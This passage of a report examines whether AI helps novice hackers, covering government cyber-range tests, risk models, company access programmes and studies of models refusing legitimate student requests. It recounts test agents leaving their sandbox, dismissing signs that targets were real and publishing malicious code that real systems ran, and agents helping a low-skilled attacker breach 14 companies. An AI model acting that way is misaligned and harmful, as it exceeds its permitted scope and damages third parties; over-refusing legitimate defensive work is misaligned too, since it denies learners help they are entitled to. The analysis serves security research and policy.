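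These estimates are rough. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of those. AISI had to limit how much text each model could process so that the scores stayed low enough to compare.

### From single tasks to whole networks

AISI therefore relies increasingly on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to link many steps into a complete attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version finished it in six of ten attempts and completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten.

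AISI planted weaknesses in both ranges for models to find. Its newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

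Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that, in AISI's view, the models can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal. For novices, the most important detail is how little direction the models need, because a novice can supply a high-level goal.

But AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a novice with an ordinary account would not get the same help. Because of a setup mistake, the models also started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can spread through a network than that they can break into one from outside.

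Real products are harder for AI agents than training exercises. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, describes challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "elite" grade. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% in the first three grades. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so difficulty for people is only a rough guide to difficulty for a model.

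### How far behind are open-weight models?

A company's filters and account rules can't restrict an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still offers some protection, but people who have the model's files can often undo that training. Safeguards barely hindered AISI when it tested recent open-weight models.

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model with the most similar results and counting the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was released in June 2026. It matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on AISI's individual tasks and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the cyber ranges. Based on these results and those for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten in 2025.

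*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research organisation Epoch AI, reaches a similar figure using the newer GLM-5.3. AISI's results suggest the lag has shortened, but its two ranges overlap and Barry's estimate fits both. A lag of roughly half a year seems a reasonable working figure.

The gap in scores can look much larger than that. In July 2026, the UK and US governments' testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), about another Chinese model. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the model's overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. The leading models had improved so quickly that a model only months behind could score less than half as much.

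Opus 4.6 is one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges. By the month RAND published its retest, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's individual tasks. RAND tested only Claude models, so we don't know whether GLM-5.2 would have solved the same challenges, but it could probably have solved many of them. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

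OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months, one as capable as Astra would appear between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

### Why a solved test is not a successful attack

A test can leave out the people who would try to stop a real attack. AISI's earlier ranges had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated security controls but no security team to monitor and respond. Sperisen and colleagues think that useful tests will now need active defenders, although such tests cost much more to build and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. Tests that measure only attacks also miss the help that AI can give defenders.

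But many real organisations don't watch their systems closely either, so attackers who can choose their target may have an easier job than a model on a well-protected range. Sperisen and colleagues say it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon. However, a criminal also has to find a target worth attacking and then profit from the access. The exercises supply the target and a flag to capture, so they don't test whether an agent can do this for a novice.

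Agents may help novices most by continuing to work on problems the novices would otherwise give up on. AISI found that models kept making progress on its ranges as it let them process more text. One of its longest runs cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. Novices can increasingly pay for an agent to keep trying, though it can also use up the money repeating itself without making progress.

Tests can't measure intent, because the researchers tell the person or the model to attack. Most people who can now run an agent have no wish to break into anything. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but won't change their goals much. This is more reassuring about people who had no interest in hacking than about those who were interested but lacked the skill.

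Test scores also rose well before officials saw a matching change in attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), published in September, reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacking largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses involved was new, which suggests that AI was increasing the number and speed of attacks more than their sophistication. The NCSC's figures don't separate novices from experienced criminals.

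### Turning scores into estimates of harm

Some researchers try to bridge this gap with a risk model, a calculation that starts from test scores and ends with expected damage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine, each for a different kind of attack. They all have the same basic form:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

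The table shows how it works with invented numbers.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 6 | +20% |
| Chance of success | 10% | 13% | +30% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | +10% |
| Expected yearly harm | $10 million | $20.6 million | +106% |

Four fairly small increases more than double the harm because they multiply. Errors in the estimates multiply too, so if each increase were really half as large, the harm would rise by 46% instead of 106%.

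For the figures without AI, Murray and colleagues used reports on past attacks and had one expert review each model. For the figures with AI, they used scores from two benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges. Nine security experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a particular score, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The team then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total harm.

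The experts made these estimates for only one of the nine kinds of attack. For the rest, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The simulated and real experts gave similar estimates of the chance of success, but the simulated experts were more certain of their estimates and often predicted less uplift in quantities such as the number of attackers.

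In seven of the nine models, the AI of 2025 increased the expected harm. AI did not consistently help low-skilled attackers more than high-skilled ones, or the reverse. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions, and this seems right, because the conversion from benchmark scores to uplift rests entirely on expert judgement. The experts disagreed more about the number of attackers and attempts than about the chance of success, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates are therefore least certain for the more capable AI that governments most want to know about.

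They are still useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks agents will tempt many more novices into crime can raise the number of attackers and see how much the result changes. Trials like RAND's could replace some of the guesses about success rates, but not those about how many people will decide to attack.

### When practice agents reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

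In each case, Anthropic had given the model a CTF challenge and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models got into the real systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

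The models responded differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and carried on, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

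Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it disclosed a fourth incident and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It now thinks the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and pursued the task recklessly. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that it was not a simulation, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This analysis is Anthropic's own, and METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate.

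According to Martin, models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a similar incident, in which some agents that AISI had deliberately given internet access acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time.

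These lessons apply to learners who run agents on practice exercises. A learner's computer is normally connected to the internet, and it has to be if the agent uses a commercial model, because the model runs on the company's servers. A learner who tells an agent to find the flag without saying where it may look has recreated much of the situation in Anthropic's tests. The practice platform permits attacks only on its own machines.

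Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had clearly listed the systems in scope. A learner can easily write such a list, but the Mythos 5 run is a good reason not to rely on instructions alone. Running the agent on a separate virtual machine that can connect only to the practice target and the AI company's servers is safer. Learners should also watch the agent and stop it if it goes elsewhere. Beginners may find this hard because they may not recognise an unfamiliar address as somebody else's system. Anthropic's runs also lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the company did not find a January incident until August.

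Learners who use released models have some protection that these tests lacked. Anthropic found that the automatic filters on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. Open-weight models have no such filter unless the user adds one. Training platforms could reduce the risk for everyone by running learners' agents on isolated machines that the platforms manage, as pwn.college already does with students' work. Beginners then wouldn't have to set up the restrictions correctly themselves.

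## Have beginners used AI to carry out real attacks?

At least one apparently has. In June 2026, the security research group OALABS described an attacker with little evident skill who had used AI agents to break into at least 14 companies. Two other cases made headlines in 2026 because the suspects had used ChatGPT, but neither suspect was clearly a beginner.

| Case | Legal position | Known prior skill | Harm | What the AI did |
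|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandai Channel, Japan | Arrested, has admitted it | Programming since about age nine or ten | Cancellation of 46,812 accounts | Wrote code |
| Court documents, Sydney | Has pleaded not guilty | Not reported | Alleged access to 8,769 restricted documents | Allegedly wrote code |
| 14 companies | No reported arrest | Apparently low | Theft of data and login details, no confirmed profit | Acted as an agent |

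### The Bandai Channel teenager

According to Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service*, Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old in July 2026 on suspicion of obstructing business. They say he cancelled 46,812 accounts on the video streaming service Bandai Channel in under four hours one evening in November 2025. He admitted it and said he had no grudge against the company.

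Antoniuk reports in *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* that the service stayed down for more than a month while the operator repaired its systems and refunded subscribers, but Jiji Press says the company suspended it briefly. The boy also obtained members' email addresses and usernames, though police found no sign that anyone had misused them, according to Automaton's *15-year-old arrested in Japan over alleged cyberattacks on Bandai Namco*.

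ChatGPT was probably less important than Automaton's headline phrase, "ChatGPT-generated malware", suggests. The boy had taught himself to program in primary school, and police say he found the weakness himself. Hiru News' *Teen accused of deleting 46,000 anime accounts* quotes him as saying that he wrote the code, found it slow, and then completed it in a different programming language with ChatGPT's help. If that is accurate, the uplift was mainly in speed, and ChatGPT didn't turn a beginner into an attacker. It may still have added to the damage, because a slower program might have cancelled fewer accounts before the company noticed.

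### The Sydney court documents

The Sydney case concerns an online registry of court files in New South Wales, which holds sensitive material such as violence orders and details of children. Lang reports in *Smartphone ban for alleged hacker after massive breach* that, from late January 2025, someone used a registered account to access 8,769 documents. Police charged a man, now 40, that April. Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty to four counts of accessing restricted data. In September 2026, the court adjourned the case for two weeks.

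Prosecutors allege that ChatGPT wrote scripts for downloading the documents in bulk. The "coaching" they say he sought from it was about what to tell the police, not how to hack.

The defence has indicated that it may not dispute that he did some of what prosecutors allege. It argues that prosecutors must prove he knew he had no permission, and that recklessness is not enough. His conversations with ChatGPT could therefore matter more as evidence of what he knew than of how he got the documents. His lawyer says he asked the chatbot whether what had happened was unauthorised or a crime.

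Journalists haven't reported whether he could program before he used ChatGPT, and writing a script to download many files is a routine programming task. So even if prosecutors prove everything they allege, we will learn little from the case about whether AI helps beginners hack.

### The attacker who breached 14 companies

The third case is much better documented because the attacker ran his AI agents on a server he had broken into. The server's owner discovered him, copied his working files and gave them to OALABS. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* draws on more than 1,000 agent sessions, which include the attacker's instructions and the models' written reasoning. He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5, but also used OpenAI's Codex.

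The AI clearly acted as an agent here, since the attacker gave it vague instructions and it looked for weaknesses, wrote the code, ran it and collected the data. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes OALABS as concluding that he "did not need to be an expert operator". The AI companies' safeguards did little to stop him. The logs from all the sessions contain only nine policy violations from Claude and one from Codex.

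OALABS inferred his lack of skill mainly from these instructions. They show how little he had to explain to the agent, but an expert who trusts an agent might also give it short, vague instructions. His mistakes are better evidence that he lacked skill. He asked Claude to edit a CV that contained his full name and education history, and later confirmed his home internet address to the agent. Based on this and other evidence, the researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

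He did have some ability, however. He had copied his Claude installation from a software developer's server, and his files included other stolen installations. But Claude helped with at least one of those thefts, so we can't tell how much he could have done alone.

The logs don't confirm that the hacker made any money. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports that he tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency and failed. He seems to have found breaking in easier than profiting from it, even though the agents gave him several suggestions when he asked how to make money from the data.

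RAND's retest involved no novices, and this case fills part of that gap. The attacker apparently had little skill and targeted real companies using released models with their safeguards on. We can't tell from this case what share of beginners could do the same.

### What companies say about low-skilled users

More than a year earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) described a similar user, a novice who built malware beyond their own ability. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) says this person was using Claude to improve their skills, so this is one of the closest published cases to AI acting as a teacher. But nobody tested what the novice could do without Claude.

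Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes someone in the UK who sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not build or repair the complex parts without Claude. "Technical competence is outsourced rather than acquired," the report concludes. This describes delegation well, though it is based on the seller's conversations with Claude. The report describes advertisements and prices but no victims, so it is evidence that a low-skilled person could make capable malware, but not that anyone used it successfully.

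OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive capabilities from its models. That statement would remain true even if the number of attackers rose because AI let thousands of beginners use a well-known attack for the first time.

Amazon may have found an example in early 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Amazon's security staff linked AI to the compromise of more than 600 network security devices. They judged that the hacker or hackers had limited technical ability and had used well-known techniques on a large scale.

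The largest set of cases is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers gave each account a risk score based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

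Guru and colleagues say that more low- and mid-skilled users were using Claude in live attacks as well as in preparation, but don't say how many. Preparation was still much more common. Of the 832 users, 560 used Claude to help develop malware, while 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores.

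They also found that a user's skill was a weak predictor of risk. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of its variation. Claude graded skill from users' requests and tool use, so it would have had the same difficulty as OALABS in telling a beginner from an expert who says little.

The choice of accounts may also have weakened the correlation. The study covers only accounts with enough detail to classify, and investigators may look more closely at accounts whose users are skilled or whose activity is dangerous. If so, the study would mostly miss unskilled people who achieve nothing dangerous, and skill would seem to matter less than it does among everyone who misuses Claude.

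### Does skill still matter?

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, reached a different conclusion in August 2026. Its *Keep going bro, you've got this* examines AI records that hackers had accidentally exposed and concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices made malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and they could hardly improve them.

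One person wanted a program for flooding websites with traffic and didn't seem to understand the code the AI wrote. They got a basic version, but the AI began to object, and they had to keep persuading it to fix problems. They already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, so even limited success could harm someone.

Another operator, who had some security experience but less programming skill, repeatedly asked AI to explain basic web technology and how to run the code it generated, much as a student might ask SENSAI. The AI also ran more than 500 commands for the operator. Some of the records suggest legitimate consultancy work, so Talos couldn't say whether all of the activity was misuse.

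Talos's findings conflict less with those of Guru and colleagues than they seem to. Talos looked at how well people's projects worked, while the risk score also counts dangerous intent and potential harm. An unskilled person who asks for help inside a stolen network can score highly even if the attack goes badly. Talos's conclusion is more relevant to whether AI replaces skill, but it comes from individual cases, not a comparison under equal conditions.

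Anthropic's latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), goes further than either and says that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. One of its main examples is a lone French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. But with Claude's help, the activist also built specialised tools and exploited a previously undocumented weakness, and the report doesn't establish what they could do beforehand.

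Another case involved two Chinese computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company, so they were hardly novices. The report supports the claim that one person can now do the work of a team, but it is weaker evidence that the person can be a beginner.

### What the cases leave out

All these reports describe people who got caught or left records where someone could find them. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones it found. A company also sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer may leave no record that any AI company can see.

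Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models. That is unsurprising, because Talos collected many of its records from computers running programs such as Claude Code and Codex. We can't infer from this result which models attackers in general prefer.

OALABS and Talos both depended on attackers' mistakes, so their cases may include too many beginners. Reporters probably cover beginners who succeed more often than those who give up. Ten successful beginners could lead to the same ten news reports whether 20 people had tried or 20,000. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how common such attacks are or how often they succeed.

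Criminal cases also can't show what the person would have done without AI, because they have no comparison group like the one in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues. The man who breached 14 companies might have used other people's hacking programs, attacked fewer companies or done nothing. The Bandai case offers a clue, because the boy says he had already written a program himself.

No published case appears to involve a purpose-built training tutor such as SENSAI or TryHackMe's Echo. The attackers used general chatbots and agents, as we would expect if those are more useful for attacks. But tutor use could also go unreported. Training platforms don't seem to publish misuse reports like those from Anthropic and OpenAI, and an attack would show no sign that the attacker had learned from a tutor a year earlier.

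These tutors also have far fewer users than ChatGPT. SENSAI has 2,742 documented learners. Even if every attack by one of them would have become public and none did, the share of learners who become attackers could still be as high as about one in 900 (the 95% upper limit). If only a tenth of attacks became public, the limit would be about one in 90. These are upper limits, not estimates, and the real share may be close to zero, but the lack of published cases is too little evidence to show that.

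## What do AI companies allow, and can learners get access?

Most of the attackers in these cases used models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies let people practise hacking on systems they have permission to attack, but their automatic filters block many of the requests this involves. Each company runs a trusted access programme that relaxes the safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. These programmes are mainly for people who already work in security. Neither has a separate route for students, and neither company's usage policy mentions CTFs.

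### Permission and filters

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans using Claude to exploit weaknesses without the system owner's authorisation, write malware or knock a service offline. These bans don't apply to legal security research, testing or tool development on systems the user owns or has permission to test. A learner who attacks a practice machine on a platform such as picoCTF should therefore be within the rules.

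OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) include a broader ban on breaking into or damaging someone else's system. People in OpenAI's trusted access programme, Daybreak, must also accept a Cyber Abuse Policy. OpenAI tells applicants that this policy forbids compromising a system's integrity, confidentiality or availability, including through dual-use work that is malicious, unauthorised or beyond what the owner has authorised, so having some permission is not enough, as in the Allison case.

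Students can also break the rules without attacking anyone. OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty, and Anthropic forbids submitting AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution. Someone who secretly used either company's model in a contest that bans AI could break these rules. Both companies also forbid bypassing safeguards, so if a model refuses to help with a legitimate exercise, the student is not allowed to try to trick it.

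The filters are stricter than the policies, so refusals are likely. Anthropic has published the four categories its filters use on Claude Fable 5.

| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Hacking, penetration testing, exploit development | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding weaknesses that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
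| Benign | Education and certifications, debugging, questions about past vulnerabilities | Allow |

The apparent exception for learners, "Education and certifications", probably covers explanations more than practice, because hacking itself is in a blocked category. A student can ask how a memory bug works, but the filter should block a request for help finishing an exploit for it.

Many of the questions that students ask a tutor fit both the benign and the high-risk categories on Anthropic's list. Students often ask for help with debugging, which is benign, but a student who asks why their half-written exploit crashes is also asking for help with exploit development, which is high-risk. It's unclear from the list which category applies.

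Anthropic also blocks some harmless requests on purpose. A filter that stops only clearly dangerous requests will miss some disguised ones, so the company sets the threshold lower and accepts more false alarms. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A block therefore doesn't mean the user has broken a rule, as both companies acknowledge.

### How access came to depend on identity

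In September 2025, a new section of Anthropic's usage policy on breaking into computers and networks took effect for all users (Anthropic, 2025). During 2026, both companies moved towards giving some users more help than others.

OpenAI began with a pilot in February, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It reasoned that restrictions meant to prevent harm were also hindering legitimate work, and that more trusted users could safely have fewer of them. In April it extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) lists security education among the activities that approved users could continue to support, which is the closest OpenAI has come to naming teaching as a reason for access.

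Anthropic's programme initially had a single level. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approval lifted the blocks on high-risk dual-use work but not on prohibited work. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Anthropic then released Fable 5 on 9 June and took it offline days later, after a US government order restricted its use by foreign nationals. The model returned with tighter filters.

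OpenAI split its programme into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in August, and Anthropic introduced three tiers in October. The table combines OpenAI's current rules with those in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported weaknesses |
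| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals aged 18 or over, and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, incident response |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Advanced security testing, vulnerability research |

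Even in its highest tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

Individuals also have to prove who they are. Anthropic asks for a government photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie. OpenAI requires a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key, a small physical device that protects the account if someone steals the password. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports a 1 September deadline for the key, but OpenAI later extended it to 1 October for existing users.

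### What approval adds for a learner

The main obstacle for someone learning offensive security is that individuals can apply only for the access tiers meant for defence. Anthropic allows exploit development only for organisations, and OpenAI limits its most permissive models to organisations.

In OpenAI's tests, the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, helped little with advanced attacks. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a set of requests involving tasks such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95%.

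Blue made so little difference because it removed only the separate filters around the model. OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse, and Blue didn't change that training. A beginner's exercise is much easier than these requests, so the figures don't measure how often GPT-5.6 Sol would help with one. But a student who expects Blue to make it help freely with hacking will probably be disappointed. On GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue doesn't relax the safeguards at all.

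The higher tiers favour people who are already qualified. A company's own testing team can support its application to Anthropic by showing that its members have certifications such as OSCP. Smaller testing firms may need two certified testers and at least a year in business. These are reasonable ways to identify professionals, but they exclude most people who are still trying to enter the profession.

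OpenAI's subsidies follow a similar pattern. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with limited resources. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) prioritises groups such as water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. It doesn't mention students or security courses.

### Why a request cannot prove a training purpose

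Asking learners to explain what they are doing doesn't reliably distinguish them from criminals, because a criminal can send the same request with the same explanation. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody can reliably deduce a user's true intent from the request alone.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with the same exploit, and ten of them are attackers. Half of the 990 learners mention that they are doing an exercise. All ten attackers claim the same because they expect it to help. Of the 505 people who mention an exercise, 2% are attackers, compared with none of the 495 who don't. In this invented example, mentioning an exercise is slight evidence against good intent, even though 98% of the people who do so are telling the truth.

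Real requests can be just as ambiguous. OpenAI found that many requests from one malware operation could equally have come from people doing ordinary work on software, cryptography or browsers, and it closed the operation's accounts.

The model can't easily check the target either. In Anthropic's CTF tests, models broke into real organisations while treating them as part of the exercise. The operator of a training platform knows which machine a learner is attacking and could in principle vouch for the learner, but neither company's programme has a procedure for this.

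Linder and colleagues would instead judge requests by their technical content. They consider how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do and how much expertise the answer supplies. They weigh this against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such help. They found that three leading models refused one request and complied with another for the same actions because the opening words differed. Judging requests by technical content avoids this inconsistency.

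This could work quite well for beginners, whose exercises mostly involve well-known techniques that a search engine would also explain. It would help advanced students less. A difficult exploit is just as useful to an attacker whether or not a student requested it, and few ordinary defenders need one, so both factors would count against the request.

### Have the filters wrongly blocked learners?

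AI models have refused legitimate requests from learners, although the most detailed evidence concerns older models and students who were defending networks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. All of the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3.

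The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (making it more difficult to attack), even though this work is clearly defensive. They also refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests without them.

Models refused students more often when they mentioned the competition or said they had permission (21.8%) than when they didn't (11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make false ones. This is plausible, and the example with 1,000 people would lead us to expect it. But students may also have mentioned permission more often when asking for something sensitive.

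To separate the two explanations, Campbell and colleagues removed the claims and tried again, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but their description suggests they reworded only the requests the models had refused. Models don't always answer the same request the same way, so some of those requests might have succeeded on a second attempt without any rewording.

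Campbell and colleagues report a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of permission. Judging by their other percentages, only about ten requests combined the two. The study also counted vague, generic answers as refusals, though some students might still have found those answers useful.

Evidence about newer models is mostly anecdotal. SC Media, citing The Register, reports that users complained in April 2026 about Claude Opus 4.7 blocking cybersecurity teaching materials and lab exercises. More than 30 complaints about Claude's filters appeared on one site that month, but some concerned other subjects, such as biology. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says that many professional defenders faced high refusal rates. Refusals were also common in RAND's legal exercises.

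We know that filters sometimes block legitimate requests, but not how often today's filters block students working on hacking exercises. A researcher could measure this by running a sample of real questions from students to AI tutors, such as those from Arizona State, through current models.

### A 16-year-old on a school team

OpenAI turns down anyone whose identity check shows they are under 18, so a 16-year-old can't get Daybreak access as an individual. Anthropic's programme page gives no minimum age, but describes individual applicants as independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters. Even if Anthropic approved a pupil, Defense Access wouldn't cover writing exploits.

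The pupil can still do a lot with a standard model. OpenAI's policies allow for teenage users, while Anthropic sets its age limits in its terms of service, which the pupil would need to check first. A standard model should explain concepts, discuss old vulnerabilities and help debug ordinary code, and it may well help with beginner cryptography or forensics puzzles. The filters are more likely to block help with challenges that require an exploit.

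A coach's options are less clear. A school can apply to OpenAI as an organisation, but OpenAI allows only approved internal users, and its rules don't specify whether pupils count as internal. Anthropic's Red Team Access requires background checks and evidence of professional testing, which hardly any school could supply. If a coach builds a tutor on Claude instead, Anthropic's extra guidelines for products that serve minors apply.

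These limits probably matter less for a beginner's learning than for the team's chances in a contest against older rivals with better access. Pupils can also get around the limits by using an open-weight model, which requires no identity check.

### A university with its own tutor

A university can build a tutor like SENSAI on a standard model without joining either programme. OpenAI requires prior approval for companies that resell direct access to its models, but not for developers who use a model to power a feature of their own product. A tutor that asks questions and explains errors should trigger the filters less often than one that writes exploits.

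The university risks losing access in the middle of a course. OpenAI monitors its most cyber-capable models for suspicious activity, and a class of students practising attacks may look suspicious. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI tells developers to attach a separate identifier to each user's requests. If the university does this, OpenAI may suspend only the student concerned, after warnings and a human review. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation.

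A suspension lasts up to seven days unless the university successfully appeals. Seven days is more than half of a typical module in a 15-week course with nine modules, like the one at Arizona State. The identifiers are therefore an easy precaution. A university that also logs students' sessions could check whether a flagged request came from an exercise.

Approval would help staff more than students. Anthropic names universities among the organisations that can apply, and lecturers might use the access to write and test new exercises. But Red Team Access is limited to 75 people, far fewer than the 720 students in the Arizona State course, and all of them must belong to the testing team named in the application. Defense Access has no default limit on users, but it is meant for people who regularly do security work, and it doesn't cover exploit development.

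It is also unclear whether students count as members of the university or as its customers. Anthropic's approved users may test their own organisation's systems, and a student who attacks a university practice machine is arguably doing that. But if Anthropic regards students as customers, the tutor becomes a customer-facing product, which needs separate approval. OpenAI's ban on passing Daybreak access to external users raises the same problem. A university should get a written answer from the company before it gives students a tutor with relaxed safeguards.

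### A commercial training platform

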